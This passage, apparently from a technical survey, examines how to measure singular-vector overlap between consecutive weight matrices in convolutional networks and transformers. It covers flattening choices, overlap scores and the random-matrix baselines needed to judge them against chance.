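The August 2026 preprint *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) makes the connection between the two kinds of alignment explicit. Nyström drops the power law and examines only whether WᵀW and the AGOP share eigenvectors. They do exactly when their commutator, the difference between their products in the two orders, is zero. This commutator equals Wᵀ(KP − PK)W, where P = WWᵀ. Multiplying by Wᵀ on the left and W on the right suppresses mismatches in weak singular directions, so WᵀW and the AGOP can appear aligned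 even if K and P are not.

For bias-free, fully connected networks, Nyström splits KP − PK into four terms. One comes from mismatches further downstream, one from variation in the gradients between examples, and one from the activations. The fourth comes from the imbalance between adjacent layers, WWᵀ minus the next layer's WᵀW, a matrix that linear networks conserve.

In regression experiments, the activations' mismatch with P did not shrink even as training reduced the relative error about a thousandfold. At the interior layers of deeper networks, the imbalance term and the downstream term largely cancelled. This held across the depths and widths tested and on two regression benchmarks. Nyström concludes that alignment depends on the layer and on the part of the spectrum, and that training does not guarantee it. Each layer's weights can therefore align closely with its gradients even when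 write-read overlap between neighbouring weight matrices is low.

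## Which matrices are compared and how their overlap is scored

To measure write-read overlap, researchers have to decide which matrices count as consecutive and how to reduce two sets of singular vectors to one number. Either choice can change the result for the same network from 0 to 1.

### Turning convolutions into matrices

The weights of a fully connected layer already form a matrix. A convolutional layer's kernel is a four-dimensional array of shape (c_out, c_in, h, w), for output channels, input channels, filter height and filter width. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, flatten this array into a matrix with c_out rows and c_in·h·w columns, which they describe as similar to the method of *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022). Meller and Berkouk (2023), in *Singular Value Representation*, flatten it the same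 way. Each row holds all the weights that produce one output channel. For example, a 3 × 3 layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels becomes a 128 × 576 matrix.

The flattened matrix maps a small patch of the input to a single position of the output. The whole layer maps one feature map to another, and its singular values differ from those of the flattened matrix. For a one-dimensional signal with one channel and the kernel (1, 1, 1), the flattened matrix has the single singular value √3 ≈ 1.73. For a long signal, the singular values of the convolution range from 0, for patterns that sum to zero over any three neighbouring positions, to 3, for constant signals.

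Flattening also makes the singular vectors of consecutive layers differ in length. The left singular vectors of the 128 × 576 matrix have 128 entries, one per output channel. If another 3 × 3 layer follows, its right singular vectors have 128 × 9 = 1,152 entries, one for each combination of input channel and filter position, so the inner product of the two is undefined.

Yunis and colleagues solve this by using only the centre position of the next kernel, which leaves 128 entries. They also tried scoring each position separately and averaging over all positions, but chose the centre partly because the edges of the filters were less well aligned. Choosing the position after seeing the scores biases the reported overlap somewhat upward. They don't specify whether they rescale the central slice to unit length. Without rescaling, a unit vector spread evenly over nine positions has a central slice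 of length 1/3, so its overlap cannot exceed 1/3.

Meller and Berkouk keep all the positions. Let u be a left singular vector of the first layer, and V a right singular vector of the second, reshaped so that it has one row per channel and one column per filter position. If there were no activation between the layers, the image that the first layer writes along u would reach the second layer's direction V through a single K × K filter. The entry of this effective filter at position z is

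f(z) = Σ_c u_c V_{c,z},

the inner product of u with the slice of V at that position. The score is the squared Frobenius norm of the filter, Σ_z f(z)². It lies between 0 and 1, and reaches 1 only if V has the channel pattern u at every position where it is not zero.

The two remedies can disagree completely. Suppose V equals u/√2 at the position left of centre, −u/√2 at the position right of centre, and zero elsewhere, so that it detects vertical edges in the image written along u. The effective filter has the entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 and scores 1, while the central slice is zero and scores 0, so the centre-only score misses a real connection. However, the effective-filter score doesn't depend on the signs or layout of the entries. Where the image is uniform, the two entries cancel and the second layer receives nothing along V, but the score is still 1.

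Meller and Berkouk mention a second flattening, which merges the filter positions with the output channels and gives a matrix with c_out·h·w rows and c_in columns. In one analysis, they flatten the earlier layer the first way and the later layer the second way. Both sets of singular vectors then have one entry per shared channel, so their lengths match.

This mixed version seems the closest to the linear theory. In a network with no activation between two convolutions, multiplying the earlier kernel's output channels by any invertible matrix A and the later kernel's input channels by A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. Under gradient flow, this symmetry implies that W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant, where W₁ is the earlier kernel in the first flattening and W₂ is the later kernel in the second. The mixed version therefore compares the directions that balancedness forces to match.

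Many CNNs also have pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring positions. Meller and Berkouk ignore them because pooling doesn't change the number of channels. Ignoring average pooling introduces no error, since it is linear and treats every channel alike. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so ignoring it means ignoring another nonlinearity besides the activation.

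### Pairs of matrices in a transformer

A transformer block has several matrices, and the signal doesn't pass through all of them in sequence. Yunis and colleagues compare five pairs of matrices in a 12-layer language model. The table lists the pairs in signal order, with sizes for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 attention heads per layer. W_in and W_out are the first and last matrices of the MLP block.

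| Pair | Vectors to compare | Space they share in Llama-3.1-8B | What lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_K | left with left | one head, 128 dimensions | a rotation that depends on position |
| W_V and W_O | left with right | one head, 128 dimensions | averaging over tokens |
| W_O and W_in | left with right | residual stream, 4,096 dimensions | skip connection and normalization |
| W_in and W_out | left with right | MLP hidden units, 14,336 dimensions | activation and gate |
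| W_out and the next W_Q, W_K, W_V | left with right | residual stream, 4,096 dimensions | skip connection and normalization |

For the two pairs inside a head, Yunis and colleagues score each head separately and average over the heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 query heads share 8 key and value heads, so each W_V feeds four output matrices. By the same conservation argument, W_VW_Vᵀ is balanced against the sum of W_OᵀW_O over those four matrices. A test of the linear law should therefore stack the four output matrices into one before taking the SVD. Comparing W_V with each of them separately could give a low overlap even in an exactly balanced group.

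Stacking can also hide information. Many implementations store W_Q, W_K and W_V as one tall matrix, and Yunis and colleagues use this matrix when they track singular values. Its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V. If W_Q has much larger weights than W_V, the top reading directions of the stack are mostly those of W_Q, and a good match between the previous block and W_V would barely affect the overlap score.

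Llama's gated MLP blocks have two input matrices, "gate" for the nonlinear gate and "up" for the linear signal. Both write to the same hidden units, so either can take the place of W_in, and a paper has to specify which it used.

The choice of pairs can also bias scores upward in other architectures. For an LSTM, a recurrent network that stacks four weight matrices into one, Yunis and colleagues report the submatrix with the highest alignment.

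### Which layer comes next

In a network without skip connections, such as VGG, each layer's output goes only to the next layer. In a transformer or a ResNet, the output stays in the residual stream, where every later block can read it. A 12-layer transformer has 24 sublayers, counting attention and MLP separately. This gives 276 pairs in which the later sublayer can read the earlier one's output, and only 23 of those pairs are consecutive.

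Yunis and colleagues compare only matrices that feed directly into each other, to keep the number of comparisons down, and they list this as a limitation. Distant blocks, such as the third and the ninth, could therefore overlap strongly even when neighbouring matrices score low. Which matrices are neighbours also depends on the architecture. In some transformers, including the Pythia language models, the attention and MLP parts of a block run side by side on the same input, so W_O doesn't feed W_in of its own block.

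Same-side continuity avoids this problem because comparing W_Q in one layer with W_Q in the next requires no assumption about which block receives which output. Jeong and colleagues sort the matrices of a Llama block by whether they read from or write to the residual stream. W_Q, W_K, W_V, gate and up read from it, so their right singular vectors lie in it, while W_O and the MLP's output matrix write to it, so their left singular vectors do.

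### Folding in gains and biases

Yunis and colleagues leave out the learned gains of normalization layers, though they acknowledge that these may be crucial. The gains γ can be folded into a reading matrix W by replacing it with the effective matrix W·diag(γ) and setting the gains to 1, which leaves the network's output unchanged. LayerNorm's mean subtraction can also be folded in, by subtracting from each row of W·diag(γ) its mean. The remaining step divides the token's vector by its length, which changes its scale but not its direction.

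Without folding, the overlap depends on how scale is arbitrarily split between gains and weights. Doubling one gain and halving the corresponding column of W leaves the network's output unchanged but changes W's right singular vectors. The folded matrix stays the same.

Batch normalization in CNNs usually comes right after a convolution, so its scaling is folded into the earlier layer's matrix, W. After training, it multiplies each output channel by γ/s, where s is the channel's standard deviation recorded during training, so the folded matrix is diag(γ/s)·W. Folding changes the left singular vectors and removes the effect of W's row lengths, which the normalization cancels.

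Whether to fold depends on the purpose of the measurement. Folded matrices show whether the next layer responds most to what the previous one amplifies. Testing the conservation law requires the raw weights, because the law applies to those. But normalization breaks the law between most pairs of matrices, so raw weights are the natural choice mainly for the value and output matrices within a head.

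Biases, the constants that many layers add to their output, matter less. A bias vector b acts like an extra column of W whose input is always 1. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) accordingly replaces W₁W₁ᵀ with W₁W₁ᵀ + bbᵀ in its balance condition, but measures overlap using W₁ alone. In its experiments, the bias added at most 0.7% of σ₁² along the strongest direction, so leaving it out made little difference there.

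### Scores for individual directions

Let uⱼ be the j-th left singular vector of the earlier matrix and vₖ the k-th right singular vector of the later one, both ordered by decreasing singular value. The simplest score is |⟨uⱼ, vₖ⟩|, the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for parallel vectors, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 for perpendicular ones.

All these entries together form a matrix. Yunis and colleagues plot the first 100 entries on its diagonal, where j = k, and summarize them by the mean of the top ten:

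a = (1/10) Σᵢ₌₁¹⁰ |⟨uᵢ, vᵢ⟩|.

This corresponds to the linear prediction in its strictest form, with directions matched rank by rank.

Meller and Berkouk square the entries instead. If the vectors vₖ form a complete basis, the squared entries for one uⱼ sum to 1, so each is the share of uⱼ that lies along vₖ. Absolute values don't generally sum to 1. For example, if uⱼ is spread evenly over 100 vectors, the absolute entries are each 0.1 and sum to 10, while the squared entries are each 0.01 and sum to 1. Squaring also makes moderate overlaps look much smaller. For the same pair of vectors, an absolute score of 0.3 becomes a squared score of 0.09.

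Jeong and colleagues add a weighted score, because the top direction may carry only a small part of a matrix's strength. They define it for same-side continuity, with the right singular vectors of two adjacent layers. Its write-read counterpart would be

Σₖ (σₖ² / Σⱼσⱼ²) · |⟨uₖ, vₖ⟩|,

where the σₖ are the singular values of the earlier layer. The later layer's singular values don't enter, so exchanging the roles of the two layers can change the result.

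### Scores for subspaces

Let B(p, q) be the sum of ⟨uⱼ, vₖ⟩² over the first p left singular vectors and the first q right singular vectors. Meller and Berkouk show that B(p, q) equals the squared Frobenius norm of the product of the projections onto the subspaces spanned by these two sets of vectors. B(p, q) is at most the smaller of p and q, and reaches this maximum when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one.

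They use these sums to estimate how many directions two layers share. Their "internal dimensions" are the p and q for which B(p, q) most exceeds pq/n, its expected value for random directions in n dimensions. They tested this on 100 × 100 orthogonal matrices made of two random blocks, to which they added increasing noise. The estimate recovered the size of the first block up to a certain noise level and fluctuated around 50 beyond it. An internal dimension near half the number of available dimensions may therefore mean that the layers share no block.

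When p = q = k, dividing ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²_F by k gives the subspace overlap, where Uₖ and Vₖ hold the first k singular vectors of each kind. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) uses this formula with k = 64, but applies it to block Jacobians rather than weights.

Subspace overlap is an average over principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on up to the k-th. Their cosines are the singular values of UₖᵀVₖ, and the subspace overlap is the mean of the squared cosines:

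‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²_F / k = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k.

The full list of angles shows whether an overlap of 0.5 comes from half the directions matching perfectly or from all of them matching partially. The smallest cosine measures how well the worst-matched direction aligns, so a lower bound on it holds for every direction in the subspace. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) proves a bound of this kind for the strongest group of directions in the last two layers of a deep linear network.

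### Where the scores disagree

Suppose the earlier matrix has two nonzero singular values, 5 and 2, with left singular vectors e₁ and e₂. The σ² weights are then 25/29 ≈ 0.86 and 4/29 ≈ 0.14. The table gives the scores for five possible choices of the later matrix's top two right singular vectors, where e₃ and e₄ are perpendicular to e₁, e₂ and each other.

| Later matrix's v₁ and v₂ | Mean diagonal entry | Subspace overlap (k = 2) | Principal angles | σ²-weighted mean |
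|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₂ | 1 | 1 | 0°, 0° | 1 |
| e₂ and e₁ (swapped) | 0 | 1 | 0°, 0° | 0 |
| both rotated by 45° within the plane of e₁ and e₂ | 0.71 | 1 | 0°, 0° | 0.71 |
| e₁ tilted 45° towards e₃, e₂ tilted 45° towards e₄ | 0.71 | 0.5 | 45°, 45° | 0.71 |
| e₁ and e₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0°, 90° | 0.86 |

The mean diagonal entry is 0.71 whether the vectors rotate within the shared plane or tilt out of it. The later layer loses none of the signal if they rotate within the plane, but half of the squared signal if they tilt out of it.

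In the swapped case, the right score depends on the singular values. If the later matrix also has singular values 5 and 2, this is the turned pair from the linear theory, whose product has singular values 10 and 10 instead of 25 and 4. A subspace overlap of 1 does not reflect that mismatch. If the singular values are 5 and 4.99 in both layers, the swap barely changes the product's singular values, and the diagonal score of 0 is misleading.

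#### Near-equal singular values

Individual singular vectors are also very sensitive to noise when their singular values are close. If W₁W₁ᵀ is diagonal with entries 25 and 4, and noise adds 0.5 to both off-diagonal entries, its eigenvectors turn by 1.4 degrees and the overlap of u₁ with its former direction is 0.9997. If the diagonal entries are 25 and 24.9, the same noise turns the eigenvectors by 42 degrees and the overlap falls to 0.74. In both cases, the two eigenvectors still span the same plane.

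When singular values are exactly equal, their singular vectors can rotate among themselves, not just swap places as Yunis and colleagues describe, even in a perfectly balanced network. If the top ten singular values of a balanced network were equal and the software returned randomly rotated vectors, the top ten diagonal entries would average only about 0.26.

Subspace overlap is sensitive to close singular values only at the boundary between σₖ and σₖ₊₁. The top-k subspace is stable if σₖ is much larger than σₖ₊₁, but if the two are close, noise can replace a direction just inside the boundary with one just outside it. One such replacement removes 1/64 of the score at k = 64 and all of it at k = 1. In a matrix with a flat spectrum, most directions are near the boundary for any k, so changing k doesn't help.

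#### The choice of k

A large k raises subspace overlap regardless of training. Two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space must share at least 2k − d dimensions, so with d = 768 and k = 512 the overlap is at least 0.5 for any two matrices. At k = d it is always 1. At smaller k, the overlap expected by chance is still above zero and has to be subtracted or reported.

By contrast, adding weak directions usually lowers the diagonal mean. If the top three directions match and the other seven are nearly perpendicular, the mean over ten is about 0.3. A score with a fixed cutoff can therefore fall only because the network has concentrated its strength in fewer directions.

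Two layers can also use different numbers of directions. Suppose one layer writes to 2 dimensions and the next reads strongly from 10, including those 2. With k = 10, the two shared directions contribute only 0.2 to the subspace overlap, and the earlier layer's other eight left singular vectors are arbitrary because their singular values are zero. The block sum B(2, 10) reaches its maximum of 2, which correctly shows that the later layer reads everything the earlier one writes. Reporting overlap for several values of k, or plotting the block sums, keeps the conclusion from depending on one cutoff.

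#### Leaving out the singular values

Except for the σ²-weighted mean, all of these scores use singular values only to order the vectors. One benefit, as Meller and Berkouk point out, is that multiplying a layer by a positive number doesn't affect the score. Most ReLU classifiers without biases also make the same predictions after such a change. But the singular values can change in many other ways without affecting the score. For example, a layer with singular values 5 and 4.99 can have an overlap of 1 with a layer with singular values 5 and 0.01, even though the two layers are far from balanced.

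Weighting can change the score considerably. In a 16-layer residual network with ReLU, Jeong and colleagues found a mean absolute cosine of 0.96 between the top right singular vectors of adjacent layers, but a σ²-weighted mean of 0.25. The top direction must have accounted for roughly a quarter of the total σ² or less, and the weaker directions matched poorly. However, the weighted mean still pairs the k-th vector of one layer with the k-th of the next, so swaps and rotations lower it as they do the unweighted diagonal.

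In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged but can change all the scores. For example, if both matrices are diagonal with entries 5 and 2, their top directions match and |⟨u₁, v₁⟩| is 1. Dividing the first neuron's incoming weights by 5 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 5 gives diagonals of (1, 2) and (25, 2), and |⟨u₁, v₁⟩| drops to 0. This matters less when training keeps each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights close to balance, as ReLU's diagonal conservation law does from a balanced start, and more when comparing networks with different initializations or optimizers. Rescaling every neuron to have equal incoming and outgoing norms before scoring would remove the ambiguity.

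None of the scores accounts for the activation function, either. If u₁ and v₁ both equal (1, −1)/√2, their overlap is 1, but ReLU sets one of the two coordinates to zero, so only half of a signal along u₁ reaches v₁. If both equal (1, 1)/√2, ReLU passes positive signals in full and removes negative ones. Rotating both layers' singular vectors by the same angle can turn one case into the other without changing any overlap score.

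| Score | Used by | Does not depend on | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute inner product of uⱼ and vₖ | Yunis and colleagues | signs, singular values, all other directions | either vector's singular value is close to another one |
| Mean of the top ten diagonal entries | Yunis and colleagues | signs, singular values, matches off the diagonal | strong directions swap or mix, or fewer than ten of them matter |
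| Squared inner product | Meller and Berkouk | signs, singular values, all other directions | singular values are close, or readers compare it with unsquared scores |
| Cumulative block sum B(p, q) | Meller and Berkouk | order and rotation within each block | a maximum over p and q suggests a shared block where none exists |
| Subspace overlap | Fernando and Guitchounts, on Jacobians | order, rotation and strength within the top k | k is large relative to d, σₖ is close to σₖ₊₁, or strong directions meet weak ones inside the subspace |
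| Principal angles | *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, through the smallest cosine | order, rotation and strength within the top k | one weak direction determines the largest angle, or k is badly chosen |
| σ²-weighted mean | Jeong and colleagues, for same-side continuity | signs, the later layer's singular values, matches off the diagonal | directions swap or mix, or the two layers have very different singular values |

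## How much overlap random matrices would show

All the overlap scores are above zero even for unrelated layers. An absolute cosine of 0.1 is typical for two random directions in a 64-dimensional attention head, but it is eight times the chance level in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. A measured overlap therefore means little unless it is compared with the overlap between random matrices of the same size.

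### Two random directions

A matrix of independent Gaussian entries has no preferred direction, so each of its singular vectors is equally likely to point anywhere. Let x be a uniformly random unit vector in n dimensions, and y any unit vector chosen independently of x. In coordinates whose first axis is y, ⟨x, y⟩ is the first coordinate of x. The squares of the n coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same mean, so

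E⟨x, y⟩² = 1/n.

The chance level holds if one layer's directions are uniformly distributed and independent of the other layer's, whatever the other layer's structure.

The whole distribution follows from writing x as z/‖z‖, where z holds n independent standard normal numbers. For large n, ‖z‖ is close to √n, so √n⟨x, y⟩ is nearly standard normal, and n⟨x, y⟩² tends to χ²(1), the distribution of a squared standard normal number. Meller and Berkouk base their significance test on this limit. A standard normal number has a mean absolute value of √(2/π), so the mean absolute cosine is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.80/√n. *On the largest principal angle between random subspaces*, by Absil, Edelman and Koev, gives the exact density of t = ⟨x, y⟩², which is proportional to t^(−1/2)(1 − t)^((n−3)/2). Its upper tail is thinner than that of χ²(1)/n, which matters when n is small.

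| Dimension n | Mean squared cosine | Mean absolute cosine | Absolute cosine that 5% of random pairs exceed | Typical largest absolute cosine in an n × n table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0156 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 128 | 0.0078 | 0.071 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 768 | 0.0013 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.086 |

A transformer with a 768-dimensional residual stream often has 64-dimensional heads. On a heat map with one colour scale for both, untrained heads would look more than three times as aligned as untrained layers. Multiplying each score by √n corrects for this by making the chance mean 0.80 for any dimension n. Dividing by the chance level also corrects for it, but the largest possible ratio then depends on n. It is 10 in a 64-dimensional head and 80 in a 4,096-dimensional stream. A raw score of 0.3 is three times chance in the head and 24 times chance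 in the stream, so it is safest to report the raw score alongside the chance level.

Averaging doesn't change the chance mean, but it narrows the spread. The mean of the top ten diagonal entries, the score that Yunis and colleagues use, would exceed about 0.14 in 5% of random 64-dimensional tables and about 0.04 in 5% of random 768-dimensional tables. The σ²-weighted mean has the same chance mean because its weights sum to 1, but its spread is wider when one singular value dominates.

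For the 256-dimensional layers in Jeong and colleagues' network, the formula gives a mean absolute cosine of 0.05. Before training, the top right singular vectors of adjacent layers had a mean absolute cosine of about 0.04, which matches the formula within sampling error for a network with 15 such pairs.

### Convolutional layers

For convolutions, Meller and Berkouk score the squared norm of the K × K effective filter that connects a left singular vector u, with c entries, to a right singular vector V, with cK² entries. If V is random, its squared length divides almost evenly among the K² filter positions, with about 1/K² at each. (For 64 channels and a 3 × 3 filter, the shares typically deviate from this by about 17%.) The slice of V at each position points in a random direction, so its squared inner product with u is roughly χ²(1)/(cK²). Adding up the K² nearly independent positions gives

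score ≈ χ²(K²)/(cK²).

For random convolutional layers with c channels and K × K filters, the mean overlap score is 1/c, the same as for a fully connected layer with c units. The standard deviation is √2/(cK), which for 3 × 3 filters is a third as large as for a fully connected layer. With 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters, 5% of random convolutional scores exceed 0.029, compared with 0.060 for fully connected layers. Applying the fully connected threshold to convolutions would therefore miss real connections.

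Scoring only the centre slice needs a different baseline. The centre slice of a random unit vector with 9c entries has an average squared length of 1/9, so its typical length is 1/3. Without rescaling, its inner product with u has a mean absolute value of √(2/(9πc)), the same as for two random unit vectors in 9c dimensions. For 64 channels this is 0.033, and rescaling the slice to unit length raises it to 0.10. Comparing unscaled scores with 0.10 will make moderate real overlap look like chance.

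Without rescaling, the chance level also depends on how training distributes weight across the filter. If the centre slice grows from length 0.33 to 0.6 while its direction stays random, the expected score rises from 0.033 to 0.06. Rescaling removes this effect, and so does the mixed flattening, in which both vectors have c entries from the start.

### Searching a whole table

An n × n table of cosines has so many entries that some are likely to be high by chance. In a 64-dimensional head, the largest of the 4,096 random entries is typically about 0.45, which would look like strong alignment if a paper reported it alone.

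Meller and Berkouk draw an edge between two singular directions if their squared cosine exceeds a value that 15% of random pairs would exceed. In their small classifier of handwritten digits, with 40 units per layer, this value is about 0.052, or an absolute cosine of 0.23. Each pair of 40-unit layers has 1,600 pairs of directions, so about 240 edges should appear by chance. The threshold works for thinning out a picture, and a concentration of edges among the strongest directions would be informative, but a single edge is not evidence of a connection. Keeping the probability of even one false edge in the whole table below 5% requires an absolute cosine of about 0.60. (The χ² approximation gives 0.66 because it overstates the tail at n = 40.)

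The linear theory avoids most of this problem because it specifies in advance which entries should be large. Testing |⟨u₁, v₁⟩| uses one entry per pair of layers, and averaging the top ten diagonal entries also gives one number per pair. Tests across layers, heads and training checkpoints still need correction, but for dozens of comparisons instead of millions.

Choosing a block by its excess over chance is a search too. The sum B(p, q) of squared cosines over the first p and q directions has mean pq/n and variance

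2p(n − p)q(n − q) / (n²(n − 1)(n + 2)).

The variance is largest when p and q are both n/2, where the standard deviation is about 0.35 for large n. Random noise is therefore most likely to produce its largest excess near the middle of the table. This explains why Meller and Berkouk's estimate of the shared dimension settled around 50 for 100-dimensional matrices dominated by noise. Repeating the search on random matrices would show how large an excess to expect by chance.

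### Random subspaces and their angles

The subspace overlap ‖UₖᵀVₖ‖²_F/k is the sum of k² squared cosines, divided by k. For random matrices, each squared cosine has mean 1/n, so the chance level is k²/(nk) = k/n. For k = 64 and n = 4,096, it is 0.0156.

The overlap varies little around this level. From the variance formula with p = q = k, the standard deviation is about √2(1 − k/n)/n, which is 0.00034 in this example, or 2% of the chance level. Small deviations from chance can therefore be statistically clear without being important. Fernando and Guitchounts measured a mean overlap of 0.016 between the Jacobians of neighbouring blocks in the language model Gemma 4 E4B, where n is 2,560 and the chance level is 0.025. This mean is 17 standard deviations below chance, using the standard deviation for a single pair of random subspaces. The measured subspaces are nearly perpendicular, as random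 ones would be, but they overlap less than random ones do.

If a study reports principal angles, each angle needs its own baseline. Absil and colleagues derived the joint distribution for two random k-dimensional subspaces with n ≥ 2k. With λᵢ = cos²θᵢ, the density is proportional to

∏ᵢ<ⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ| · ∏ᵢ λᵢ^(−1/2)(1 − λᵢ)^((n−2k−1)/2).

This distribution is known in random-matrix theory as a Jacobi ensemble. For k = 1, the first product disappears, leaving the density of a single squared cosine. For larger k, the first product makes nearly equal angles unlikely.

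When k and n are both large, the λᵢ range from 0 to about 4(k/n)(1 − k/n). For k = 64 and n = 4,096, the upper end is 0.062, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.25 and an angle of about 76 degrees. The best-matched directions in two random subspaces therefore have a cosine 20 times that of two random vectors. The worst-matched directions have a typical cosine of about 0.001, so a smallest cosine clearly above zero is hard to get by chance.

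In small spaces, chance overlap is easier to mistake for an effect of training. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) shows that the principal angles between random half-dimensional subspaces spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees as the dimension of the space grows. Two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional head therefore nearly share some directions, even without training.

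### Structure that every layer shares

Uniform randomness is often too weak a null hypothesis. Rejecting it shows that two sets of directions have something in common, but every layer in the network may share it.

A shared mean direction is one possible cause of above-chance overlap. If 10% of the squared length of each layer's top singular vector lies along the same fixed direction and the rest is random, any two layers have an absolute cosine of about 0.1, however far apart they are. That is eight times chance in 4,096 dimensions. Training can easily produce such a direction. Each gradient step changes a matrix by outer products of gradients with the layer's inputs, so a large average input adds weight along its own direction. In a residual stream, the inputs to different blocks can share much of their average.

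Some evidence suggests that a layer's reading directions, its right singular vectors, follow its inputs. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the right singular vectors of weight matrices in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs. In one of BERT's MLP input matrices, singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum had cosines above 0.5 with their best-matching eigenvector, well above the roughly 0.12 expected by chance when picking the best of 768. If neighbouring layers have inputs with similar covariance, they will tend to read from similar directions even without any coordination between their weights.

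A few high-variance channels can raise the overlap between unrelated vectors well above the usual chance level. If the coordinates of two unit vectors have independent random signs, and the i-th coordinates have expected squares pᵢ and qᵢ, then the expected squared cosine is Σᵢpᵢqᵢ. This equals 1/n when the squared length is spread evenly over n channels. If four of 4,096 channels carry half the squared length of both vectors, split equally among them, the sum is about 0.063, or about 256 times the usual chance level, even though the signs are still unrelated.

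This overlap counts as alignment if the question is about signal flow, because a layer that reads from the four busiest channels receives much of what the previous layer writes. Balancedness, however, predicts that two particular layers adapt to each other, and the overlap is poor evidence of that.

### Stricter controls

The simplest control is the same network at initialization. If the initial weight matrices are independent Gaussian draws, their overlap should match the uniform baseline, so for weights this control is mainly a check on the code and the normalization of the score. It is much more informative for Jacobians, because an untrained block already contains a skip connection.

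Fernando and Guitchounts measured two kinds of overlap in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. Before training, overlap between the Jacobians of neighbouring blocks was exactly at the chance level of 0.016. Overlap between each block's leading output directions and its own leading input directions averaged 0.95 in the middle layers before training and 0.65 after. Training lowered this second overlap, but comparing 0.65 only with the baseline for uniformly random subspaces would suggest that training had greatly increased it.

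Comparing non-adjacent layers of the trained network keeps the shared means and busy channels that training creates, which an untrained network lacks. If layer 10's writing directions overlap with layer 20's reading directions as much as with layer 11's, the overlap is not specific to neighbours. This comparison works in residual networks because their blocks all use the same stream coordinates. In a plain network like VGG, the fifth unit of one layer has no relation to the fifth unit of a distant layer, so the overlap between distant layers would fall to chance even if every layer had the same kind of busy channels.

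To test whether the overlap is significant, one can pair the same matrices in thousands of random orders and count how often the mean overlap is at least as high as in the true order. But layers at similar depths may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to one feeding the other. To control for depth, one can compare the later layer's writing directions with the earlier layer's reading directions, because the layers are equally close together but no signal travels from the later one to the earlier one.

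Neither control suits a hidden layer in a plain ReLU network, where only one matrix writes to the layer and only one reads from it. If training starts from balanced weights, the conservation law for ReLU keeps each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors equal in length, so the same neurons have the largest weights in both matrices. If a few neurons dominate, the top singular vectors of both matrices concentrate on them and overlap more than uniformly random vectors would.

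A control with matched row and column norms can distinguish this effect from a closer match. The easiest is to flip the signs of randomly chosen rows of W₁, which preserves every row norm, column norm and singular value, as well as the magnitude of each coordinate of the left singular vectors. The expected squared overlap is then Σᵢuᵢ²vᵢ², where u is the original left singular vector of W₁ and v is the right singular vector of the next layer. Any overlap beyond this comes from the relations between neurons, which the ReLU law does not constrain. In the two-neuron example, flipping the sign of one row of W₁ changes the overlap from 0 to 1.

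Shuffling all the entries of a matrix is less suitable here because it also changes the row and column norms. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) instead uses it to test whether large singular values come from correlations between entries or from a few very large entries. Shuffling keeps the very large entries, which can still produce unusually large singular values.

### Which singular vectors differ from noise

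Random-matrix theory also predicts the singular values of a single random matrix. If an n × m matrix with m ≤ n has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. In large matrices, they lie between σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n(1 + √(m/n)). In a trained weight matrix, values above the upper edge are outliers, and their singular vectors are natural candidates for learned directions.

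Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested image classifiers, including fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the fully connected layers of pretrained AlexNet and VGG networks. Most singular values still looked random after training. The entries of a random singular vector should follow a normal distribution with variance 1/m, where m is the vector's length, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could not reject this for most of the trained networks' singular vectors. Only vectors with the largest singular values clearly deviated.

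This supports choosing k near the number of outliers when measuring overlap, instead of fixing it at 10 or 64. Directions from the bulk of the spectrum probably still have their random initial values, which are independent between layers, so including them pulls the score towards chance.

There is less evidence for convolutional layers. Thamm and colleagues tested the singular vectors of only one, in a small CNN, and found deviations from random-matrix predictions at both ends of the spectrum. They considered this result less reliable because the matrix had a rank of only 300.

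A random-looking vector may also carry learned information. Thamm and colleagues trained one network in a "lazy" regime, where weights barely change, and its singular vectors passed the randomness test throughout. Yet replacing one layer's trained weights with their initial values reduced test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%. They recommend analysing the change in the weights since initialization, which did have a low-rank learned part.

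A more basic limitation of these tests is that they examine one matrix at a time, so they cannot show whether write-read overlap is at chance, which requires measuring the overlap itself. For example, if W₁ is a random Gaussian matrix and W₂ is its transpose, each passes every test of randomness. Yet W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, so the left singular vectors of W₁ match the right singular vectors of W₂ perfectly.

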